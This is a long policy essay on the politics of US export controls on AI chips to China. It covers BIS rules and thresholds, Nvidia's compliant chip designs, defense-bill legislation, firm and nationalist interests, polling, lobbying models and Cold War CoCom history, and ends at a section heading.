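# Nationalist and multinational interests in AI chip export controls

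## AI chips, export licenses and who decides

An export control is a legal restriction on sending a product, software or technology abroad, and governments usually enforce it by requiring a license. The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment. In October 2022 the United States put broad new controls, aimed mainly at China, on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Biden and Trump administrations have since tightened and loosened those controls several times.

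Officials and lawmakers who worry about China's military want strict rules. Companies that design chips want to sell them, companies that buy chips in bulk want priority, and allied governments want to protect their own toolmakers. A president may see the rules as something to trade. Their success depends a good deal on who has the legal power to decide, which for most questions is a fairly small number of people in the executive branch.

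### A short list of suppliers

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers need them to train a model on huge datasets and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both tasks require many chips. For scale, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government limited how much computing power a foreign data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

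A control on a product like this only works if the product comes from few places, and AI chips do. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms supply the machines in the factories (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Allen and Goldston (2025) note in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the newest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

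China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, but its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls this the central bottleneck for Chinese AI. Pottinger argues for strict controls, so his view alone is limited evidence, but Alibaba's top AI scientist made a similar assessment in January 2026. The scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

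A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai never enters the United States, but the United States claims jurisdiction over many such chips under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. The United States still depends on other governments, because American firms do not make every machine or part that matters. Allen and Goldston quote a US official conceding, soon after the 2022 controls were introduced, that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

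### From Congress to a license

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has delegated much of that power to the president by statute, but for a long time the export laws had expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how Congress let these laws lapse and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. Apart from one ten-month renewal, the whole system relied on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018.

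The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Because the act has no expiry date, the president no longer needs Congress to renew this authority. To take it back, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president can veto.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles the daily work. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods in technical terms. An AI chip goes on the list if its performance passes a threshold. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies, institutions and people that exporters may not supply with certain goods without a license. Because the Entity List identifies its targets by name, it can miss a business that a listed company sells. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls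 and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, a listed company that sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers.

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, and they have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the dispute goes to a committee of officials, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries, who vote, and finally to the president. The agencies must finish within 90 days, but the president has no deadline.

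BIS also decides in advance how it will treat each class of application, and this can matter more than the license requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its merits. Refusals are rare overall. In 2019 BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods, approved about 85%, denied just over 1% and returned the rest without action. Exporters who expect a refusal often do not apply, so the denial rate slightly understates how restrictive the system is. Even so, a presumption of denial for a whole class of commercial chips is a strong measure.

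### Changing a rule without a vote

The threshold, the Entity List and the review policy are set in regulations rather than in the statute, so BIS can rewrite any of them.

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from those requirements, with narrow exceptions. According to ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, the same exemption in the previous export law meant that no comment period was required and courts could not review the rules. The president must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress of any proposed amendment to the rules and explain it, but the section doesn't give either committee the power to block it.

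The first AI chip controls took effect before the public comment period ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put its restrictions on chipmaking tools into force on October 7, 2022, and those on chips on October 21. Comments were due by December 12.

BIS can loosen controls as quickly as it tightens them. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), BIS released a rule on January 13, 2026 that moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China. The chips still needed a license. The rule took effect two days later. Anyone who wins a control or a relaxation in this form risks having the next set of officials undo it within days.

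### Thresholds, and chips that fit under them

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. The second was a performance score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800 (600 × 8), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nearly all applications to sell such chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS said its reasons were China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

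The rule applied only to chips that met both criteria, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did, so a designer could avoid it by changing a chip to miss one. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It sold a similarly modified H100 as the H800. This was legal, and the loss in performance was modest. Slower links do hinder the training of large models, which is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results, but each chip still calculated as fast as before.

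BIS came to believe that these chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability." The Chinese company DeepSeek later showed this was right by training its R1 model on H800s. The model impressed investors so much that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% in a day after its release in January 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, had already dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, a data-center chip now needed a full license if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It separates newer, more efficient designs from discontinued data-center chips and gaming cards, which a limit of 1,600 alone would also have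 covered. The bureau wrote in its summary that the density test was meant to "preempt future workarounds." Selling some chips below these thresholds to China required notice to the bureau and an expedited review. The rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they were.

Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 2,368. That is about half the main limit and 32 points below the 2,400 at which one part of the middle band begins. Nvidia lowered the score by leaving only 78 of the design's 144 processor blocks active, compared with 132 in the top H100. BIS calculates density using the processor's whole area, so turning off blocks lowers both the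 score and the density. The link speed rose to 900 gigabytes per second because the rules no longer limited it. The H20 also had fast memory, which suits inference and which the 2023 thresholds did not measure.

| | A800 (after the 2022 rule) | H20 (after the 2023 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit it fit under | Link speed of 600 GB/s | Performance score of 4,800, plus the density tests |
| Nvidia's figure | 400 GB/s | 2,368 |
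| What Nvidia kept | Processing speed | Link speed and fast memory |

It is tempting to read this as a game Nvidia always wins, and I don't think the numbers support that.

The second rule weakened the chips available to Chinese buyers far more than the first. The A800 matched the A100 except for its slower link speed, while the H20 had about a seventh of the H100's power on the measure BIS uses. That comparison assumes a score of roughly 16,000 for each H100, which is implied by the November 2026 limit on rented computing of 12 million points, or about 750 H100s.

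In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China by requiring a license, then reversed the decision within months. In December it agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. Khawam describes this as a departure from the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable.

### Why chip measures end up in the defense bill

If regulations are easy to reverse, people who want lasting controls have a reason to put them into law. A 2025 Congressional Research Service report lists legislation among Congress's options, as a way to resist pressure from China and industry to weaken the rules. But a separate bill on chip exports needs floor time in both chambers and then the signature of a president whose discretion it would limit.

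Congress can put chip export provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* notes that the NDAA has passed every year for half a century. A president who dislikes one chip provision in it has to accept the provision or veto the whole defense bill. The Export Control Reform Act itself became law as part of the NDAA that Trump signed on August 13, 2018, according to Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018).

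The armed services committee in each chamber drafts a version of the defense authorization bill, and the full chamber normally votes on it. Negotiators then merge the two versions into one text, which goes to the president once both chambers pass it. The chambers do not always move at the same pace. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. By November, the Senate version contained three chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

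Such measures are most vulnerable when the two chambers' bills are merged. Leaders of both chambers must agree to keep them, as must the chairs of the committees that normally handle the subject, including the Senate Banking Committee for export controls. Much of this happens in private, and the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. In December 2025 negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that both Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against it.

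### The main decisions, 2022 to 2026

Most of the dates up to August 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the date of the H20 decision in April comes from Khawam. The date used here for the November 2026 rule comes from The Vanguard USA. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* gives a date three days later.

- October 7, 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China.
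- October 17, 2023: BIS replaces the link-speed test, which brings the A800 and H800 under control.
- December 2, 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and adds 140 names to the Entity List.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- April 2025: The Trump administration blocks sales of the H20 to China.
- May 2025: The administration abandons the AI Diffusion Rule.
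- July and August 2025: The administration reverses course and approves H20 sales, in return for a share of the revenue.
- December 2025: Negotiators leave the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- January 13, 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- January 21, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip exports, by 42 votes to 2.
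- November 16, 2026: BIS releases a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries.
- Early December 2026: Congressional leaders agree to put three chip measures into the defense bill, which still awaits final votes.

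## What firms and nationalists want from export controls

A ban on selling AI chips to China takes customers away from Nvidia but leaves Microsoft with fewer competing buyers. Intel, which owns factories and has federal support for building more, has less to lose than Nvidia. Nationalists are also divided, as some want to weaken China, some want to put American buyers first, and some want President Trump to decide.

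### Sellers and buyers of AI chips

Nvidia has the clearest reason to oppose a ban, but its losses are hard to measure. Mathur reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Those sales were about 2% of the quarter's $115.8 billion in total revenue. Michael Sobolik, who favors strict controls, argues in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* (2026) that export controls don't seem to be materially harming the company.

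The 2% figure understates what Nvidia might sell in an open market, since both governments were limiting shipments at the time. Even so, the immediate cost of a ban is smaller than the value of the lost orders. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told a House committee in January 2026 that Nvidia had repeatedly said it was sold out. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a chip barred from China goes to another buyer, and Nvidia loses only the difference in price.

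Chipmakers have more at stake in future sales than in current ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A Chinese company that rewrites its software for Huawei chips during a ban has less reason to return to Nvidia afterwards. Limits on rented computing could also cost more than limits on direct sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites the investment bank Jefferies' forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. That would be 10% to 14% of annual data-center revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Nvidia replied that unfilled orders from other customers would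 make up the difference.

A broader argument for the sellers is that losing sales would reduce their research. *Decoupling Risks*, by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that wants as few chip controls as possible, models what would happen if American firms lost the whole Chinese market for semiconductors of every kind. They would have lost about $77 billion in sales in 2024. ITIF multiplies that loss by the 17.7% of revenue that American chip firms spend on research and development, and predicts that this spending would fall by about $14 billion. It also predicts that the industry would have over 80,000 fewer jobs.

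Those numbers are for a much wider break than any administration has ordered. The model also assumes that the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign firms from taking the lost business. Under that assumption, South Korean firms gain $21 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion, so the result supports getting allies to join as much as it supports opposing controls. The link from sales to research is also especially weak for Nvidia, which made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter when it sold $2.4 billion of chips to China.

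American cloud companies buy AI chips, so they may benefit from export controls. If Alibaba can't buy a chip, Microsoft or Amazon might get it sooner, and Alibaba also competes with them in renting out computing power. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act's priority for domestic buyers, while Meta and Google took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

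Cloud companies' support for export controls is limited, because they run data centers in many countries and need to send chips there. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) reports that they favored a clause letting "trusted entities" export without a license. They would do best under a rule that stops Nvidia from supplying their Chinese rivals but doesn't restrict their own shipments.

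The AI developer Anthropic supported the same bill. It needs a great deal of computing power and competes with Chinese developers who are short of it, so export controls would help it by leaving more chips for it to buy and by limiting its competitors' supply. Anthropic also says that it worries about China's use of advanced AI. Its support for the bill is poor evidence of whether commercial or security concerns matter more to it, because both are reasons to support the bill. Developers also risk having officials restrict their own products on the same grounds. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

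### Factories, tools and compensation

Integrated device manufacturers, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Micron, design and manufacture chips, while "fabless" companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, design chips but have no factories. Leung (2023), in *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition*, found that fabless companies earned an average of 48.4% of their 2021 revenue from China, compared with 26.3% for integrated manufacturers.

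Integrated manufacturers can also collect government support for domestic chip production, which fabless firms mostly can't because they don't make their own chips. In August 2022, two months before the first broad AI chip controls, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which offered $52 billion in subsidies and more than $24 billion in tax credits for making chips in the United States and for research. Leung calls the benefit a "security rent", meaning extra income that a firm earns because the state will pay more, for reasons of national security, to have production at home. Intel announced $43 billion of new investment, Texas Instruments $42 billion and Micron $35 billion, while none of the fabless firms that Leung studied announced any new plants.

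The act shows how a government can soften the loss of trade for part of an industry. Its total of about $76 billion roughly equals one year of American chip sales to China, by ITIF's figures. But the money goes to firms that build factories, and these are often not the firms that lose most from a ban on AI chips. Nvidia, for example, lost the right to sell its best products in China and had no factory to subsidize. The timing also doesn't suggest an explicit bargain in which manufacturers accepted the controls in return for the money.

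Such compensation can still matter when Beijing closes its market, because a company with subsidized American plants has somewhere else to invest. China banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, and ITIF reports that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips in China.

Toolmakers care especially about whether their foreign competitors face the same controls. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA compete with ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* says that American toolmakers face tighter limits than their allied competitors, which still sell to China in large volumes. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) makes the same complaint in promoting the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls with American ones.

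An American toolmaker would presumably prefer no controls, then controls on all toolmakers, and lastly controls on American firms alone. So it can oppose a new restriction in Washington and, if it loses, lobby to extend the restriction to ASML. ASML's preferences differ because a rule that binds only its American competitors may bring it customers. American Compass reports that 70% of ASML's 2024 sales of deep ultraviolet machines, an older type of lithography tool that can still make fairly advanced chips, went to China.

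### How chip companies talk about China

Leung tested the security-rent argument on the 30 largest semiconductor companies traded in the United States. The sample included 11 fabless firms, ten integrated manufacturers, five toolmakers, two firms that make chips for others, one design-software company and one materials supplier. If the argument is right, the integrated manufacturers should worry less about losing trade with China, and those investing in new American plants should worry least.

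Leung looked for this worry in 145 annual and quarterly reports from 2022 and 2023 that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies must tell shareholders about serious risks in these reports. Leung used word embeddings to study tone, because counting how often each report mentions China would show little about it. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "king" is closer to "queen" than to "dog". Leung used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, which other researchers had computed from Wikipedia and news text.

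The reports contained 2,869 mentions of China and 935 of export controls. For each mention, Leung computed a vector from the surrounding words, then measured that vector's cosine similarity to the vectors of eight negative terms, including "risk", "adverse" and "constraint". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Integrated manufacturers' language about China was less similar to all eight negative terms than other companies' was.

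Leung then ran a regression, controlling for revenue, to see which company features were associated with differences in how companies discussed China. The regression gives a vector of 300 numbers for each feature instead of the usual single number, and the study reports the vector's length as the size of the difference.

| Feature of the company | Size of shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated manufacturer | 0.41 | 0.02 |
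| Integrated manufacturer with new investment | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Integrated manufacturer with low reliance on China | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Integrated manufacturer with high lobbying spending | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The last three rows show shifts added to the 0.41 for being an integrated manufacturer. The shift for new investment is the largest, as expected from the argument. All four estimates are statistically significant at the 1% level.

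However, 0.52 is a length and has no direction, so it means that investing manufacturers talk differently about China, but not by itself that they are calmer. To interpret the shift, Leung looked up which words the model placed nearest to China for two imaginary companies. They included "constraint", "slowdown" and "tariff" for a fabless firm that relied heavily on China, and "lawsuit", "infringement" and "antitrust" for an integrated manufacturer with new investment.

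Those words express dissatisfaction. Leung traced the clearest example to a series of Micron filings about a Chinese company that had sued it for patent infringement. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from one firm's legal troubles, repeated from report to report. With only ten integrated manufacturers in the sample, and six that had announced investment, one firm can strongly affect the result. Mentions from the same company are not independent evidence, so the small standard errors produced by thousands of mentions may overstate the result's precision.

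The result for export controls is weaker still. Integrated and fabless firms used nearly the same language to discuss them, including words such as "tariff", "stricter" and "impose". Leung suggests that both groups fear broad controls and differ mainly over the Chinese market. The study is therefore weak evidence that subsidized manufacturers accept controls.

Leung acknowledges that the vectors came from general text rather than financial documents, that the sample has too few toolmakers to study separately, and that statements may not match actions. The draft is from April 2023, so it predates the H20 and the fight between cloud companies and Nvidia over who should get scarce chips. I would use its idea of a security rent and its revenue figures, and treat the regression as suggestive.

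### Why firms that gain from trade persuade less

A company's interests affect policy only if they reach someone with power. Leung (2025), in *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.-China Free Trade*, studied that step on a much larger scale, for trade with China in general. Leung collected 58,960 annual reports from 2001 to 2022 in which 11,300 companies mentioned China. Leung then used a language model to label sentences in which companies described exporting to, importing from or investing in China, and sentences in which they complained of discrimination or stolen intellectual property. Leung used the same method to find criticism of trade with China in congressional floor speeches.

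Leung used lobbying records to connect firms to legislators. A firm counted as tied to a legislator if it had lobbied on a bill the legislator sponsored. For each legislator in each year, Leung added up the interests of the tied firms, weighted by the strength of each tie. Leung then compared legislators using regressions that controlled for party, ideology, committees, state and year.

Legislators with more exposure to firms that complained of Chinese discrimination made more critical statements. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between legislators, was associated with 85.4% more such statements. The same increase in exposure to firms that gained from trade was associated with 52.9% fewer.

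Leung concludes that the critics of trade mobilize legislators better than its beneficiaries do, but those two numbers alone don't support this. A fall of 52.9% divides the number of statements by 2.1, while a rise of 85.4% multiplies it by less than 1.9, so the beneficiaries look at least as effective at reducing criticism as the critics are at increasing it.

Two further tests provide evidence of the imbalance. Legislators whom pro-trade firms lobbied were no more likely to defend trade with China than other legislators. And in a model of which legislators stay completely silent, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to complaints cut the chance of silence from 75.2% to 61.1%, while a comparable increase in exposure to pro-trade firms raised it only to 83.3%.

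This is probably because legislators have to defend their positions in public. Accusing a Chinese company of stealing American technology appeals to voters' sense of fairness, while defending trade with China invites questions about the country's military and human rights record. A firm that profits from trade can therefore buy some silence from legislators, but it has trouble finding any who will defend that trade publicly.

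The study can't fully separate persuasion from selection. Firms may lobby on the bills of legislators who already agree with them, and Leung's controls for earlier rhetoric don't remove every prior difference between legislators. The study also measures legislators' speech rather than their votes. Still, the pattern fits recent chip bills fairly well. The AI OVERWATCH Act passed its House committee almost unanimously in a public vote. Nvidia succeeded in December 2025, when negotiators privately dropped the GAIN AI Act and nobody had to defend selling chips to China.

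### Four kinds of nationalist

Security hawks want to limit China's military and AI capabilities, even at a cost to American companies. David Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee that "compute is the lifeblood of the AI economy." He cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000. On this view, every chip sold to China reduces a lead that Chinese factories can't yet close.

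Hawks on export controls come from both parties. When Trump approved H200 sales, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that "we are literally handing away our advantage." Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes him but argues that a control's benefits must justify its damage to other interests, including American firms' position in world markets. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a lead in computing matters, and how soon.

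Economic nationalists start from the complaint that, over the past 25 years, American companies went to China for profit, handed over their technology and lost whole industries, from solar panels to telecommunications equipment. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who introduced the Senate version of the GAIN AI Act, called it "simply an America First amendment," according to The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Cass told the House committee that "the people's representatives, not multinational corporations," should set national policy. American Compass wants to prohibit all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

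In *Trump’s reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, Cass also cites the hawks' evidence, saying that the American share of the world's AI computing power rose from 51% to 74% after October 2022, while China's fell from 33% to 14%. The controls probably contributed, but American companies were also spending enormous sums on data centers at the time, and the shares alone don't show how much each factor mattered.

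While chips are scarce, hawks and economic nationalists have little reason to disagree, because a sale to China both strengthens a rival and leaves an American buyer waiting. In August 2026 American Compass joined the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action in a letter asking House leaders to put three chip bills into the defense bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which the signers complain in a single sentence that legal sales limit American capacity and strengthen China's. If the shortage ended, only the military argument would still apply.

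Trump has also allowed sales on the condition that the government takes a share. His administration approved H20 sales in return for part of the revenue, and later put a 25% tariff on H200 chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Officials have defended the H200 sales on other grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem," Financial Express reports. This is an argument for promoting exports, and it would apply equally well without the tariff.

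CSIS's *Export Controls* criticizes officials for using the controls to raise revenue and gain leverage in trade talks. A government collects its share of the revenue only if the chips are sold, so a president who values that money has a reason to refuse a ban, regardless of the security case for it.

Loyalists care most about keeping the decision with Trump. Even without a firm view on the chips themselves, they can oppose a bill that lets Congress review chip sales because it would limit the president's room to bargain. Conservative influencers made this argument against the AI OVERWATCH Act. This puts loyalists in direct conflict with Cass, who wants Congress to intervene because he thinks the White House made the wrong decision.

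All of these people can call their position "America First". The free-market conservative Stephen Moore could too. He argues in *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* (2026) that controls threaten American dominance by shrinking the market for American products. The label is therefore a poor guide to how a politician will vote on a chip bill.

### What voters say

In polls, Americans generally favor restricting chip sales. American Compass (2026) and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters in May and found that 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China. Another 33% would allow sales of only less advanced chips, and 9% would also allow the most advanced. Republicans were the strictest, with 67% supporting a complete ban compared with 50% of Democrats, even though a Republican president was approving sales.

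American Compass campaigns for such a ban, but its questionnaire gave arguments for both sides. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,023 likely voters that described two bills in one sentence each, with no arguments against them. The AI OVERWATCH Act had 66% support and 13% opposition, and the MATCH Act had 63% and 14%. More than a fifth of respondents were unsure about each. Most respondents probably knew little about either bill beforehand, so their answers mostly measure reactions to phrases such as "strengthen congressional oversight".

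The same public favors doing business with China. In the American Compass poll, 66% wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation at his May summit with Xi Jinping, and only 12% wanted a harder line. Even among respondents who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, 55% wanted a deal. In a separate May poll, reported in OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), 7 in 10 wanted to prohibit sales of sensitive technology to China, while 58% opposed higher tariffs on Chinese goods.

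None of these results shows that chip exports would change anyone's vote. Leung cites earlier research in which voters paid little attention to trade and rarely punished politicians over it. In a March 2026 survey for a coalition of artists and other creative workers, safeguards on AI were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The coalition also has a cause to promote, but its survey is a useful check on polls that ask only about China. Legislators risk little by supporting a ban, and so far a president also seems to risk little by loosening one.

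### Two theories of coalition

If voters leave politicians fairly free, organized groups have more influence over the outcome. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how such groups combine. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for the day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, while the bootleggers supply money and effort.

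In the politics of AI chips, the security hawks resemble the Baptists and the cloud companies resemble the bootleggers. The comparison suggests looking at the details of a bill, because a group with a commercial interest will try to shape them. The "trusted entities" exemption, for example, would have exempted large cloud companies from needing a license but did nothing to keep chips from China. The comparison doesn't imply that the hawks are naive or that the policy is bad, since a rule can serve the public and also enrich someone.

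Yandle's account is less helpful in explaining why such a coalition sometimes loses. For that it helps to have a model in which the two sides have weights. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman proposed one in 1994, in *Protection for Sale*. Each organized group tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that gives the highest value of

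G = C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is general welfare and *a* is the weight that the government puts on welfare. A group will offer up to what a policy is worth to it. For a simple choice between a ban and no ban, the government therefore behaves as if it added up the organized groups' gains and losses, then added *a* times the change in everyone's welfare. Organized groups count in both terms, and everyone else counts only in the second.

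Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban costs chipmakers 10, earns cloud companies 6 and gives the public a security benefit worth 14. General welfare then rises by 10 (−10 + 6 + 14). Let *a* be 0.5. The last row gives the security benefit its own weight of 1, which is not in the original model, to show the effect of a government that cares more about security.

| Situation | Organized groups | Weighted welfare | Total | Result |
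|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chipmakers lobby | −10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −5 | Ban fails |
| Cloud companies lobby for the ban | −10 + 6 = −4 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | +1 | Ban passes |
| Only chipmakers lobby, security weight doubles | −10 | 0.5 × (−4) + 1 × 14 = 12 | +2 | Ban passes |

In the first row, the ban fails even though it would make the country better off, because only the chipmakers lobby. The result changes in the second row because the cloud companies now lobby for the ban, though their gain from it is the same size as before. In the third row, no new group lobbies, but a war scare or a new president has changed how the government values security.

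The model is easier to apply to a tariff schedule than to AI chips. Leung argues that it explains little about trade with China after 2000, because Congress passed so few laws on the subject that firms had little legislation to buy. Firms lobbied legislators anyway, and the legislators pressured the executive branch with speeches, letters and bills that never passed.

The sums spent on lobbying are also puzzlingly small beside the billions of dollars of sales at stake. In Leung's data, Nvidia disclosed just $90,000 of lobbying on semiconductor issues in the last quarter of 2022, its only such spending in recent years. According to investingLive, it had spent $3.5 million in 2025 by November. If Nvidia is influencing policy, it must also be using means that don't appear in lobbying reports, such as promises of investment or its chief executive's access to the president.

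Finally, the equation represents the government as a single decision-maker with one set of weights. An American chip bill has to get past committee chairs, the leaders of both chambers and a president, and each of them may value security, revenue and Nvidia's goodwill differently. Cloud companies and hawks can persuade most of these people and still fail because one of them blocks the bill.

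## The 1990s controls on supercomputers and satellites

In the 1990s the United States had a similar argument about exporting supercomputers and satellites to China. President Clinton loosened both sets of controls, and Congress tightened them again through the annual defense bill, in 1997 for supercomputers and in 1998 for satellites. The supercomputer law let the president keep raising the performance threshold for controls, so within a few years it covered far fewer machines. The satellite law took away the president's power to decide which export rules applied, and most commercial satellites stayed under munitions rules until 2014.

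### CoCom and its end

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. It began in 1949, and its members included Japan and most of NATO. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but members met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies and could block one another's sales. A related body covered exports to China.

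Experts disagree about how much CoCom achieved. Marks (2023) credits export controls with a critical role in winning the Cold War but expects them to work less well against China. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more doubtful, because the Soviet Union obtained much of what CoCom banned. By the early 1980s, about a thousand agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, were working to steal foreign technology.

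American agencies disagreed about how far the Soviet Union lagged in microelectronics. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead from 10–12 years to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. In a 1986 report, the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the CIA judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in the lag and blamed Soviet management more.

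The most famous violation involved milling machines, which cut metal into precise shapes. Toshiba Machine of Japan had refused to sell advanced models to the Soviets, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. It then made the sale with the Norwegian company Kongsberg, and the Soviets used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. When several companies can supply a product, each has less reason to refuse a sale that a competitor will make anyway.

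CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet collapse left its members without an agreed target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, keeps a common list of sensitive goods but lets each government decide what to license. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that members can't overturn one another's decisions, and that one member can make a sale another has just refused. Russia is a member, and China, though not a member, isn't an agreed target. An American company that lost a Chinese sale because of a control could now point to a European or Japanese competitor that was free to make it.

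### "Run Faster" and the Control Hawks

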